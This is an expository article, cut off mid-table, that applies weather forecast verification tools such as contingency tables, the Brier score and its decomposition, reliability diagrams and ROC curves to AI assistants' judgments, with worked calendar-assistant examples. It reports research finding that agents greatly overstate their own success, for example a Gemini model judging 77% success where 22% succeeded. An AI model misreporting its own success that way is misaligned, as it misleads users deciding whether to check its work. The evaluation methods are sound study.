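# Scoring AI assistants' judgments with the tools of weather forecast verification

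## What makes a forecast good, and how an assistant's judgment resembles one

Forecast verification compares forecasts with what then happened, to find out how good they are and where they go wrong. Meteorologists have worked on its methods since the 1880s, because weather services issue many imperfect forecasts that people still rely on. AI assistants are in a similar position. These programs, built on large language models, read a person's messages, answer questions and carry out tasks such as booking a meeting. They must often judge from incomplete evidence what the person wants, and an assistant that is right most of the time may still be of little use. Verification methods apply wherever such a judgment amounts to a probability for some yes-or-no fact, which meteorologists call the event. The event might be that it rains tomorrow, or that the user wants this meeting scheduled.

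### Finley's tornado forecasts

In July 1884 J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of an experiment in forecasting tornadoes. From March to May, twice a day, Finley had stated for each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States whether conditions favored tornadoes, usually over the next eight hours. A tornado forecast counted as correct only if at least one funnel-shaped cloud appeared inside the district in that time. More than 95% of the forecasts came out right. The meteorologist Allan Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled all 2,803 of them into what meteorologists call a two-by-two table, or contingency table:

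| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 (hits) | 72 (false alarms) | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 (misses) | 2,680 (correct negatives) | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Adding the hits to the correct negatives gives 2,708 correct forecasts, or 96.6%. Two months after Finley's paper, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been right 2,752 times. That forecaster would have scored 98.2% without studying the weather.

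The problem is the base rate, the share of all cases in which the event occurs, which meteorologists also call the climatological frequency. Tornadoes occurred on 51 of the 2,803 occasions, or 1.8%. When an event is that rare, correct negatives far outnumber the other entries in the table, and the percentage of correct forecasts mostly measures how often no tornado occurred.

Two other rates are calculated separately for tornadoes and quiet days. The hit rate is the share of events that the forecaster predicted, which for Finley was 28 of 51, or 55%. The false alarm rate is the share of non-events for which the forecaster predicted an event, which for Finley was 72 of 2,752, or 2.6%. A forecaster who never predicts a tornado gets zero for both rates, so that strategy no longer looks impressive. In November 1884, the logician C. S. Peirce proposed subtracting the false alarm rate from the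 hit rate, which gives Finley a score of 0.523 and a forecaster who never predicts a tornado a score of zero.

Gilbert instead subtracted the hits expected by chance, which number about 1.8 for someone who scatters 100 tornado forecasts at random over these 2,803 occasions. Finley's forecasts score 0.216 on this measure, less than half their score on Peirce's. Both measures give zero to random guessing and one to perfect forecasts. They differ because Peirce's divides the 72 false alarms by the 2,752 occasions without a tornado, so they barely lower the score, while Gilbert's compares them with the much smaller number of tornadoes and tornado forecasts. The German meteorologist Köppen thought both measures ingenious but one-sided, and doubted that any single number could express the worth of a prediction.

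A third figure, the false alarm ratio, is easy to confuse with the false alarm rate. Of Finley's 100 tornado forecasts, 72 failed, so his false alarm ratio was 72%. The online verification guide from CAWCR, an Australian center for weather and climate research, defines both figures. Both are calculated from the number of false alarms, which is divided by all non-events to get the rate and by all forecasts of the event to get the ratio. A resident deciding whether to take a tornado warning seriously needs the ratio, because it measures how often such forecasts are wrong.

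Whether Finley's forecasts were useful to that resident is a separate question, as people who responded to him saw early on. Peirce added a formula for the average profit per prediction. In 1890 a writer named Nichols argued that a weather service should prove itself by its value to the community, measured against what people would have done anyway with ordinary weather lore. Nichols also saw that a warning of a destructive gale can be worth issuing at a probability too low to justify an ordinary rain forecast: "It is not simply the likelihood of the event but its relative importance" that makes a warning wise.

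### Consistency, quality and value

About a century later, Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, separated three things people may mean when they call a forecast good. Consistency is the match between the forecast and what the forecaster believes. Quality is the match between forecasts and observations. Value is the benefit decision makers get from using the forecasts.

A forecaster who thinks rain has a 30% chance, but announces 60% because people complain more about unexpected rain than about unexpected sunshine, is inconsistent. Forecasters control their own consistency, but outsiders can rarely check it. In *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, Brooks and Doswell (1996) examined 590 temperature forecasts for Oklahoma City but could not assess consistency because they had no access to the forecasters' private judgments.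 Outsiders can, however, see when a forecast ignores uncertainty. Brown, in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, quotes Murphy's view that this is "an extreme form of inconsistency" and generally reduces quality and value the most. Finley's plain yes-or-no forecasts ignored uncertainty, and so does an assistant that silently adds a meeting to the calendar on thin evidence.

A forecast's quality is a poorer guide to its value than one might expect. In an example from CAWCR, a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is nearly always right but helps almost nobody. Doswell and Brooks describe the reverse case in *Budget Cutting and the Value of Weather Services*, though they admit it is contrived. A forecast service that is always wrong would be quite valuable to anyone who noticed, since they could prepare for the opposite. Their hail example is more realistic. Warnings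 of severe thunderstorms generally come less than an hour ahead, when a farmer can do very little for the crops, and better warnings would not change this. The farmer can buy insurance, but the long-run frequency of hail matters more for that decision than the forecast does.

A forecast's score can improve while its value to a user falls. A forecaster can raise the hit rate by predicting the event more often, but this leaves a user who suffers mainly from false alarms worse off. In 1993, Murphy concluded that the relation between quality and value is nonlinear, and that higher quality need not mean higher value unless all the aspects of quality are taken into account. The problem persists with current weather prediction models. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) evaluates them by the decisions they lead to in frost protection, heat protection and wind power operation, and argues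 that the usual comparison of forecasts with observations misses what these users care about.

### The parts of a forecast, in an assistant

To apply this to an assistant, we have to decide what corresponds to the frost, the forecast and the farmer. The fruit grower's situation matches that of a person with a calendar assistant as follows.

| Part | Weather | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Event | It freezes tonight | The user wants this meeting scheduled |
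| Stated probability | 0.3, from the weather service | 0.3, from the assistant |
| Observation | The thermometer in the orchard | Evidence of what the user wanted |
| User | The grower | The owner of the calendar |
| Action | Spraying the trees with water | Creating the calendar entry |

The event in the table is about what somebody wants, and an assistant's stated or implied estimate of this is an intent inference. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) presents the General User Model, a system that makes such estimates explicit. The model uses screenshots of a person's computer to produce propositions such as "User periodically views ice cream recipes while writing," each with a support score from 1 to 10. To verify a score of 7, which is not yet a probability, one would have to collect many propositions with that score and count how many were true.

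In other systems, the assistant's inference shows only in its actions. *ProEvent* (Li, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested agents, which in this literature are language models that take actions as well as answer. The agents read a user's chats and update the user's timetable by inserting, changing and deleting entries. They give no probabilities. Inserting a dinner implies that the agent took the dinner to be agreed, but we don't know how sure it was.

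Assistants also estimate whether they will succeed, or have succeeded, at a task. The event is then success, and a test can often supply the observation. These estimates can be far off. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that when agents judged attempts after the work was finished, Google's Gemini put the chance of success at 77% when 22% of the attempts had succeeded. Such errors matter to a user deciding whether to check the work. They are different from misreading the request, because an assistant may know exactly what the user wants and still be badly wrong about whether it can deliver it.

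Recommendations depend on the consequences of each action as well as on probabilities. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who uses a model to estimate the probability of a disease and also wants to trust it to choose what to do. At the same probability, treatment may be right if missing a case would be very harmful, and wrong if the treatment itself does serious harm. A single outcome can't verify such advice, because a patient who took a precaution and turned out to be healthy may still have had excellent advice. An evaluator can instead verify the probability against outcomes, then ask whether the recommended action was the best one given that probability and those consequences.

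The comparison with weather is weaker in two places, and both need testing. A weather service publishes a number and leaves the decision to the grower, whereas an assistant often makes the forecast and takes the action too, so its action can depart from its forecast without anybody noticing. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) measures this departure as the expected value an agent loses by taking its chosen action instead of the best action under its own estimated belief. Sun and colleagues ask models for a probability and for an action in separate prompts, and they do not assume that the reported probability is what the model "truly" believes. Murphy's problem of consistency arises here too, but it is somewhat easier to study in a model than in a human forecaster, because researchers can present the same case repeatedly and in different forms.

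An assistant's actions can also change what can be observed. Rain can be observed whether or not anyone forecast it, but if the assistant never makes an offer, nobody can observe whether the user would have accepted it. Even when someone can ask the user, intent is harder to observe than rain. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) points out that users may not yet know what they intend, while existing systems tend to settle on one reading and act on it.

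### Tools that AI researchers already use

The two-by-two table is in regular use, under other names. Li and colleagues report a "false detection rate," which is the meteorologists' false alarm rate: the share of time steps with nothing to do in which the agent changed the timetable anyway. Their "missed need rate" is one minus the hit rate. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model from 2025, had a missed need rate of 21.9%, which by itself would make it look fairly attentive, and a false detection rate of 96.5%. Its hit rate was therefore 78.1%, and Peirce's subtraction gives about −0.18. The negative score means the model was more likely to change the timetable when there was no need than when there was one.

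The names vary between papers. In *ProMemAgent* (2026), which concerns assistants that remind people of things they meant to do, false detection again means false positives divided by all non-events. *PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a "false-alarm rate" for assistants that offer help unasked, but its figures show that this is the share of offers that were unwanted, which is the false alarm ratio. On Finley's data the first measure would be 2.6% and the second 72%, so anyone comparing assistants across papers has to check the denominator first.

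Researchers also apply tools for scoring probabilities to AI systems. The best known is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1. Murphy showed in 1973 how to split it into parts, and *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) adopts this split for the confidence that language models express. Its stated reason is that the usual measure of calibration error captures only one of the parts, and so cannot distinguish a well-calibrated but uninformative forecast from one that separates likely events from unlikely ones. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a test of AI agents that forecast, computes the same parts from 350 predictions per agent. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) makes the Brier score part of the training reward for agents that estimate their chance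 of success as they work.

Fu and colleagues built an assistant that estimates how likely the user is to accept help, and offers it only when that probability exceeds a threshold they derive from the harm of false alarms and of missed help. *BAS* (2026) introduces a score for how well a model's stated confidence supports the choice between answering and abstaining, for users with different tolerance for risk. Both resemble the cost-loss model that meteorologists use to decide when a precaution is worth its cost.

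There is no common practice for following an assistant's judgment through all of these steps, from stated probability to observed outcome to benefit for a particular user. The nearest thing is a general framework for classifiers, programs that sort cases into two classes. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, connect the Brier score with the costs of errors and with net benefit curves from medicine, but they do not deal with assistants that infer what a user wants. They also used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of the three, the most common measure for such classifiers was accuracy, the share of correct answers, which Finley had used 140 years before. Fewer than 15% of the papers used the Brier score.

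The parts of such a method are even more scattered in research on assistants. *What Don't I Know About User's Preferences?* (2026) reviews assistants that act unasked. It finds that some use uncertainty to decide whether they understand a task or whether to spend more computation on it, but that they do not use calibrated estimates of the user's preferences to choose between stepping in, asking and staying silent. Combining the meteorologists' tools into one method for assistants is therefore a proposal, without the long record that the individual tools have.

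### Two calendar assistants

In an invented example, two calendar assistants, A and B, read the same 1,000 messages. In 250 of them the user wants a meeting scheduled, so the base rate is 25%. Each assistant gives a probability for every message that the user wants a meeting scheduled. We assume that someone later determines, without error, what the user wanted each time.

| Assistant | Stated probability | Messages | Meeting wanted | Share wanted |
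|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 500 | 30 | 6% |
| A | 0.3 | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| A | 0.5 | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| A | 0.7 | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| A | 0.9 | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| B | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| B | 0.2 | 820 | 164 | 20% |
| B | 0.95 | 80 | 76 | 95% |

B's probabilities match how often the user wants the meeting. Of the messages B gives 0.2, one in five comes from a sender whose meeting the user wants, and the other two values match exactly too. A's probabilities are too high in every row. But B gives the same 0.2 to 820 of the 1,000 messages, so it doesn't separate the 164 wanted meetings among them from the rest.

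Suppose each assistant creates a calendar entry whenever its stated probability is 0.5 or more. The threshold is arbitrary, and a different one would give different tables.

| | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Correct negatives | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 180 | 120 | 70 | 630 | 72% | 16% | 81.0% |
| B | 76 | 4 | 174 | 746 | 30.4% | 0.5% | 82.2% |

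An assistant that never created an entry, the equivalent of Gilbert's empty forecast, would be correct on 75% of the messages. A and B both do better, and their percentages correct are almost the same, with B's slightly higher. But A's user has 120 unwanted entries to delete, while B's user has 174 meetings missing from the calendar. Percentage correct gives both kinds of error equal weight. Someone who can delete an entry in two seconds but would lose a client over a missed meeting should pick A.

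## The Brier score and its three parts

Counting hits and false alarms for assistants A and B required a threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, a message with a stated probability of 0.5 counts the same as one with 0.9. The Brier score needs no threshold because it is calculated directly from the stated probabilities. The American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950.

The Brier score is the mean squared error of the stated probabilities, with outcomes coded 0 or 1, so lower is better. When A gives a message 0.9, the squared error is 0.01 if the user wants the meeting and 0.81 if not. An assistant that always answered 0.5 would score 0.25 on any set of messages. Brier's original formula also added the squared error for the opposite outcome ("no rain"), which doubles the score of any yes-or-no forecast. Some authors still use that scale.

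### Why honest probabilities score best

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q, but states p. The squared error will be (1 − p)² if the event occurs and p² if it does not, so the forecaster should expect a penalty of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The expected penalty is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², where p is the probability the forecaster states and q is the probability the forecaster believes. The choice of p affects only the second term, which is zero only when p equals q. Forecasters therefore get the lowest expected penalty by stating what they believe, and statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. A forecaster who thinks rain has a 30% chance but announces 60% raises the expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.30.

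Other reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If the penalty were the plain distance between probability and outcome, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for honestly reporting 30% but only 0.30 for reporting 0%. Training an assistant on that score would push its estimates toward 0 and 1. *Foresight Arena* makes a related argument against ranking AI forecasters by their trading profits, which depend on the size and timing of bets as well as the probabilities.

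### How Murphy split the score

The Brier score penalizes both honest forecasters who know little and well-informed forecasters whose probabilities are systematically too high. It doesn't show which fault a forecaster has, but Murphy's 1973 decomposition separates the two.

We group the cases by stated probability. Group k contains nₖ cases with stated probability pₖ, and the event occurs in a share oₖ of them. The algebra above applies inside each group, with oₖ in place of q, so the group's mean squared error is (pₖ − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ). The term (pₖ − oₖ)² measures calibration error, and oₖ(1 − oₖ) is the variance of the outcomes within the group. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) credits this two-part split to Sanders.

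The remaining step uses a standard result, the law of total variance. If b is the base rate, the variance of all the outcomes together is b(1 − b). It equals the average variance within the groups plus the spread of the group frequencies around b. The variance within the groups is therefore b(1 − b) minus that spread, and averaging over all N cases gives

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty,

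where

- reliability = the sum of nₖ(pₖ − oₖ)² over all groups, divided by N
- resolution = the sum of nₖ(oₖ − b)² over all groups, divided by N
- uncertainty = b(1 − b).

The name "reliability" is unfortunate because a high value is bad. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, suggest "miscalibration" instead.

### The parts for the two calendar assistants

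The base rate in the calendar example is 25%, so uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 for both assistants. The other two parts come from the groups:

| Assistant | Stated probability | Messages | Share wanted | Messages × squared gap from stated probability | Messages × squared gap from 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 500 | 6% | 0.80 | 18.05 |
| A | 0.3 | 200 | 20% | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| A | 0.5 | 100 | 40% | 1.00 | 2.25 |
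| A | 0.7 | 100 | 60% | 1.00 | 12.25 |
| A | 0.9 | 100 | 80% | 1.00 | 30.25 |
| B | 0.1 | 100 | 10% | 0 | 2.25 |
| B | 0.2 | 820 | 20% | 0 | 2.05 |
| B | 0.95 | 80 | 95% | 0 | 39.20 |

Adding up each assistant's columns and dividing by 1,000 gives its reliability and resolution:

| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0058 | 0.0633 | 0.1875 | 0.1300 | 0.31 |
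| B | 0 | 0.0435 | 0.1875 | 0.1440 | 0.23 |
| Always 25% | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0 |

The skill score is the improvement over a reference forecast, as a share of the largest possible improvement. A perfect forecast has a Brier score of zero, so the skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the assistant's Brier score to the reference's. The reference here gives every message a probability of 25%. A's skill score is 31% and B's is 23%.

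A scores better than B despite its worse calibration. Its inflated probabilities add 0.0058 to its Brier score, but it sorts the messages better, which lowers its score by 0.0198 relative to B's. B's resolution comes almost entirely from the 80 messages it gives 0.95. The 820 messages it gives 0.2 contribute very little, because they are nearly as likely to contain a wanted meeting as messages picked at random.

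Calibration error, often measured as the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, is a poor measure on its own. It is 0.07 for A and zero for both B and the assistant that always gives 25%. Ranking the three by calibration error would put A last and tie B with the constant assistant, which never reads the messages.

### Which part can be repaired

Miscalibration can often be repaired without changing the assistant. Anyone with A's record can replace 0.1 with 0.06, 0.3 with 0.2, and so on. This is called recalibration, and it would lower A's Brier score to 0.1242 and raise its skill to 0.34 if future messages resemble the old ones.

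Finley's tornado forecasts can be improved much more. Read as probabilities of 100% and 0%, they have a Brier score of 0.034. Forecasting the base rate of 1.8% every time scores 0.018, so Finley's skill is −0.90. But tornadoes followed 28% of his positive forecasts and 0.9% of his negative ones. Replacing 100% and 0% with those frequencies raises the skill to 0.14. Finley could tell dangerous days from quiet ones, and most of the error came from stating his forecasts as certainties.

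Recalibration doesn't change resolution, because each group still contains the same messages. Giving B's group at 0.2 a new label won't separate its 164 wanted meetings from the 656 unwanted ones. To separate them, B would need more information, such as the user's past replies to each sender, or a better way of interpreting the information it already has.

Resolution measures how far the groups differ from the base rate but ignores the direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case of a classifier that is always wrong. Such a classifier has the highest possible resolution and a reliability term of 1, and reversing every answer would make it perfect. High resolution therefore means that the stated probabilities contain usable information, though users may not be able to take them at face value.

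Uncertainty depends only on the messages. If a user wanted a meeting in only 2% of messages, an assistant that always gave a probability of 2% would score 0.0196, far better than A's 0.1300 on its own messages. Brier scores from different sets of cases are therefore not comparable.

This also affects comparisons of the same model over time. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models from 2024 and 2025 a set of 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, where people bet on future events. The models saw only the question and could not search the web. For Anthropic's Claude Opus, Li and colleagues split the score on questions settled before 2025, which its training data could cover, and on questions settled after mid-2025:

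| | Settled by end of 2024 | Settled after mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Resolution | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |

The Brier score improved on the newer questions, although the model's resolution was worse. Better calibration accounts for part of the improvement, but the largest change is in the uncertainty term, which depends only on how the questions turned out. Skill relative to the base rate fell from 0.11 to 0.10. The confidence intervals for reliability and resolution overlap between the two periods, so the changes in those terms are less certain than they appear in the table.

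### Bins and small samples

A and B use only a few different probabilities. A real model may give 0.62 to one message and 0.64 to the next, so each value has too few cases to calculate a frequency. Evaluators therefore combine nearby values into bins, often ten of equal width, and use the average probability in each bin.

The choice of bins changes the result. If an evaluator sorts A's messages into just two bins, below 0.5 and from 0.5 up, A's reliability term falls from 0.0058 to 0.0053 and its resolution from 0.0633 to 0.0525. The three parts then combine to give 0.1403 instead of A's actual score of 0.1300, because putting the 0.7 and 0.9 messages in one bin hides A's success in telling them apart. B's score barely changes, to 0.1449, because most of its messages already share one value. A's lead therefore shrinks from 0.0140 to 0.0046. In real tournament data, Merkle and Hartman found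 that bins of width 0.1 gave values about 0.02 lower than bins of width 0.05 for both miscalibration and resolution, on Brier's original scale, which runs to 2.

Small samples have the opposite effect, making the reliability term too large. Suppose a perfectly calibrated assistant gives ten messages a probability of 0.2. The user will want two of those meetings on average, but could easily want one or three. Squaring makes deviations in either direction positive, so this group's squared gap averages 0.016 even though the assistant has no calibration error. Chance inflates resolution in the same way. A's groups hold at least 100 messages each, so chance would add only about 0.0009 to its reliability term. Ferro and Fricker's 2012 version of the decomposition corrects for this bias.

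The problem is serious at the sample sizes common in AI research. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) tested five ways of organizing several calls to Claude Opus 4.6 into a team, such as a debate or a chain of specialists. They had each team forecast the same 100 Polymarket questions and sorted the forecasts into ten bins. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who used all ten bins would get a reliability term of about 0.017 on average by chance. The five teams got between 0.013 and 0.026. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov warn that about ten questions per bin are too few for stable estimates, and they run no formal tests on these terms alone. They still use the terms to judge five predictions they had made about the teams, and count three as upheld.

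Comparing whole Brier scores requires no bins but still takes many cases. *Foresight Arena* calculates that about 350 predictions are needed for an 80% chance of detecting that an agent's Brier score is 0.02 better than the market's. This assumes that the agent's probabilities typically differ from the market's by 0.15 and that the event occurs about half the time. Detecting an advantage of 0.01 takes four times as many predictions.

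### Weighted and mixed cases

Murphy's formula counts every forecast equally, but an evaluator may want to weight some more than others. Merkle and Hartman studied a geopolitical forecasting tournament in which four systems updated their probabilities daily on 76 questions. Some questions closed within a week and others stayed open for months, so forecasts on the long ones would have dominated a simple average. The organizers instead averaged the daily scores for each question, then averaged across questions. Merkle and Hartman proved that the decomposition still holds with this kind of weighting. The number of cases in a group becomes the sum of their weights, and the event frequencies become weighted frequencies. An evaluator could use the same method to give every user of an assistant equal weight, whether they received 20 messages or 2,000.

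However, the weights must not depend on the outcome. Suppose an evaluator multiplies the squared error by ten whenever the user wanted the meeting, because missed meetings do more harm. An assistant whose actual estimate is 20% would minimize its expected penalty by stating 71%. The harm of a missed meeting is a reason to act at a lower probability, but building it into the score would distort the stated probabilities.

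Mixed questions raise a further difficulty because "yes" may not mean the same thing throughout. It may mean that the user wants an email sent in one question and that the user wants it held back in another. Rewording a question this way reverses its answer, which changes the base rate and therefore the resolution. Merkle and Hartman deal with this by shuffling the answer labels many times and averaging the results. For yes-or-no questions, this produces a base rate close to 50%, which they call artificial, but it is at least the same for every forecaster.

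Even when the question stays the same, combining different users can make an assistant look more skillful than it is. Suppose two users have the same number of messages, and one wants a meeting in 10% of them and the other in 40%. The combined base rate is 25%. An assistant that reads no messages and always forecasts each user's own base rate gets a resolution of 0.0225 and a skill of 0.12. Its skill is zero when calculated separately for each user, against that user's own base rate.

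### What the skill score compares with

The base rate is only one possible reference. Li and colleagues used it too, and found that the four Claude models they tested beat it by 11 to 15% on the newer questions, while the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, did worse than the base rate. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, compared four models with a bookmaker. *FutureSim* (2026), which replays past world events to AI agents, gives an agent that abstains a "Brier skill score" of zero. In one of its examples, a forecast gives the eventual Super Bowl winner a 15% chance and another team 55%, and receives a negative score. This means the forecast did worse than abstaining, which is different from doing worse than the base rate, even though the two scores share a name.

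The same forecasts can show skill against one reference and none against a harder one. The best team in Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's experiment had a Brier score of 0.153. Always forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.249, so the team's skill against that reference is 0.39. The market's prices scored 0.152, so the team's skill against them is about −0.01.

Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, show how much a reference can change over time. They had ten models, most of them from 2025, forecast 150 yes-or-no markets on the exchange Kalshi at five points between each market's opening and closing. The models could search the web for material published up to that point, but they did not see the market price. The reference was the price at the same moment. These are the skill scores of four of the models:

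| Model | Just after opening | 25% of the way | 50% | 75% | Just before closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.167 | +0.059 | −0.136 | −0.165 | −0.829 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.085 | −0.095 | −0.344 | −0.595 | −0.960 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.084 | −0.250 | −0.373 | −0.510 | −0.734 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.132 | −0.401 | −0.955 | −1.018 | −1.334 |

Just after opening, four of the ten models beat the market. Just before closing, all ten did worse than the market, with Brier scores at least 73% higher. Lee and colleagues suggest that early prices reflect few trades, so a model that can search the web may be able to beat them, while late prices reflect much more information. They present this as a plausible explanation and give no confidence intervals.

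The falling skill scores do not mean that the forecasts got worse, because skill is measured relative to the market. Suppose a model's Brier score improves from 0.125 to 0.090 while the market's improves from 0.150 to 0.050. The model's skill drops from +0.17 to −0.80 even though its forecasts improved. The comparison by type of market also needs caution. Seven of the ten models beat the market when its price was within ten percentage points of 50%, and none did when the price was below 10% or above 90%. Because the price both defines these categories and serves as the reference, the result shows where the market is hard to beat, not necessarily where the models forecast badly.

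The natural reference for an assistant is whatever the user would rely on without it, as Nichols argued for weather services in 1890. If that were a simple keyword filter that scored 0.135 on the 1,000 messages, A's skill would fall from 0.31 to 0.04 and B's would be negative.

### Agents that copy the market

When a good forecast is publicly available, an agent can get a good Brier score by copying it. *Foresight Arena* is designed to expose this. Its "Alpha Score" is the market's Brier score minus the agent's, so an exact copy of the market gets zero. Both forecast the same questions, which means that uncertainty cancels out and the agent's lead has two sources:

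Alpha = (agent's resolution − market's resolution) + (market's reliability term − agent's reliability term).

An agent can therefore beat the market by sorting the questions better (resolution), by being better calibrated, or both. Prices in a busy market tend to be well calibrated already, so *Foresight Arena* expects most of any lead to come from resolution.

The test is already running, but the results published so far come from a computer simulation. The 350 predictions per agent are simulated, and the names of real models attached to them are placeholders. Three of the simulated agents start from the true probability of each event, and two start from the market price and add random noise:

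| Simulated forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed agent 1 | 0.0107 | 0.0653 | +0.0049 |
| Informed agent 2 | 0.0123 | 0.0635 | +0.0041 |
| Informed agent 3 | 0.0051 | 0.0587 | +0.0034 |
| Market copier 1 | 0.0086 | 0.0585 | −0.0015 |
| Market copier 2 | 0.0063 | 0.0477 | −0.0077 |
| Market price | 0.0079 | 0.0581 | 0 |
| Random guesses | 0.0959 | 0.0091 | −0.1390 |

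Two of the informed agents lead because of better resolution, and the third mainly because of better calibration. According to *Foresight Arena*, copiers can be identified by their lower resolution than the market. In the table, this is true of only the second copier, since the first has slightly higher resolution than the market.

The differences are also too small to rely on. None of the three positive leads is statistically significant. For the second informed agent, the binned parts add up to 0.1988, while its actual Brier score is 0.1954. This 0.0034 discrepancy is nearly as large as the agent's lead over the market.

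In their paper on an experiment with teams, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, who also wrote *Foresight Arena*, cite the copiers' losses as an "empirical observation" about two named models, grok-4-1 and glm-4-7. But the revised *Foresight Arena* says that its simulation does not measure any specific model. The team experiment used a real model and real outcomes, and none of the five teams beat the market. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov had predicted that a team whose members must reach agreement would have very low resolution and a very low reliability term. Its resolution was the lowest of the five, at 0.094, but its reliability term was the highest. They published no reliability or resolution for the market prices, so these results cannot show whether any team lost to the market because of poor sorting or poor calibration.

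## Reliability diagrams and how well AI agents predict their own success

A reliability diagram shows whether an assistant's probabilities are too high or too low, and where on the scale they go wrong. The reliability term of the Brier score summarizes calibration in one number, without these details.

### Drawing and reading the diagram

Drawing a reliability diagram takes four steps:

1. Sort the cases into bins by stated probability. Assistant A uses only five values, so each can be its own bin.
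2. For each bin, calculate the average stated probability and the share of cases in which the event occurred.
3. Plot one point per bin, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed share on the vertical axis.
4. Draw the diagonal, where the two are equal, and show the number of cases in each bin, usually as a small bar chart underneath.

Some weather services simplify the second step. *Probability Verification*, an online plotting tool from the US weather agency NOAA, uses the middle of each 10% bin instead of the average forecast in that bin. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster stated 1% on most dry days, the tool would plot those forecasts at 5%, well below the diagonal.

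A point below the diagonal means that the event occurred less often than stated, and a point above it means the opposite. These are A's points:

| Stated probability | Share wanted | Messages | Meetings wanted | Usual range for a calibrated assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6% | 500 | 30 | 39–61 |
| 0.3 | 20% | 200 | 40 | 49–71 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 100 | 40 | 42–58 |
| 0.7 | 60% | 100 | 60 | 62–77 |
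| 0.9 | 80% | 100 | 80 | 85–95 |

All five points lie below the diagonal, so A overstates the chance that the user wants a meeting, by 4 percentage points at the bottom of the scale and by 10 everywhere else.

The last column shows how far chance alone could move each point. A perfectly calibrated assistant would fall within the range about nine times in ten, but A falls below it at every point. The diagram shows these ranges as vertical bars around the diagonal. With only ten messages at 0.5, the bar would run from three wanted meetings to seven, and A's 40% would be no evidence of overstatement.

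B's three points lie exactly on the diagonal, but the bar chart shows that B gave most messages a probability of 0.2, close to the base rate. B therefore rarely distinguishes one message from another.

The same forecasts can produce drastically different reliability diagrams depending on the number of bins. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, found this when they plotted daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins. Their alternative doesn't require choosing bins. It assumes that events should never become rarer as the stated probability rises. Each stated value starts as its own group, and the method merges neighboring groups wherever the event frequency falls from one to the next, until the frequencies only rise or stay level.

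The method grouped all of a leading European forecasting system's forecasts between 17% and 38%, for which it rained 12.5% of the time, and all those between 40% and 81%, for which it rained 48% of the time. A's frequencies already rise at every step, so the method would not change its diagram.

### Recalibration

Recalibration replaces each stated probability with the height of its point on the diagram, which moves the point sideways onto the diagonal. For A, this removes the reliability term, leaves the resolution unchanged, and gives the Brier score of 0.1242 calculated earlier.

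Recalibration can still change what the assistant does. If A creates an entry whenever its probability is at least 0.5, it will now skip the 100 messages whose probability fell from 0.5 to 0.4. Its hits drop from 180 to 140 and its false alarms from 120 to 60.

With few past cases, a separate correction for each value would mostly reflect chance. Evaluators can instead fit a smooth S-shaped curve with two parameters, known as Platt scaling, or use the merging procedure above, which statisticians call isotonic regression. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes that isotonic regression was well known as a recalibration method long before it was used to draw reliability diagrams. A fair test of any correction uses only cases that played no part in fitting it.

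### ROC curves

A ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic") shows how well an assistant separates events from non-events. We start with a threshold so high that the assistant never acts, then lower it step by step and plot the hit rate against the false alarm rate:

| Assistant | Acts from | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 32% | 2.7% |
| A | 0.7 | 56% | 8% |
| A | 0.5 | 72% | 16% |
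| A | 0.3 | 88% | 37.3% |
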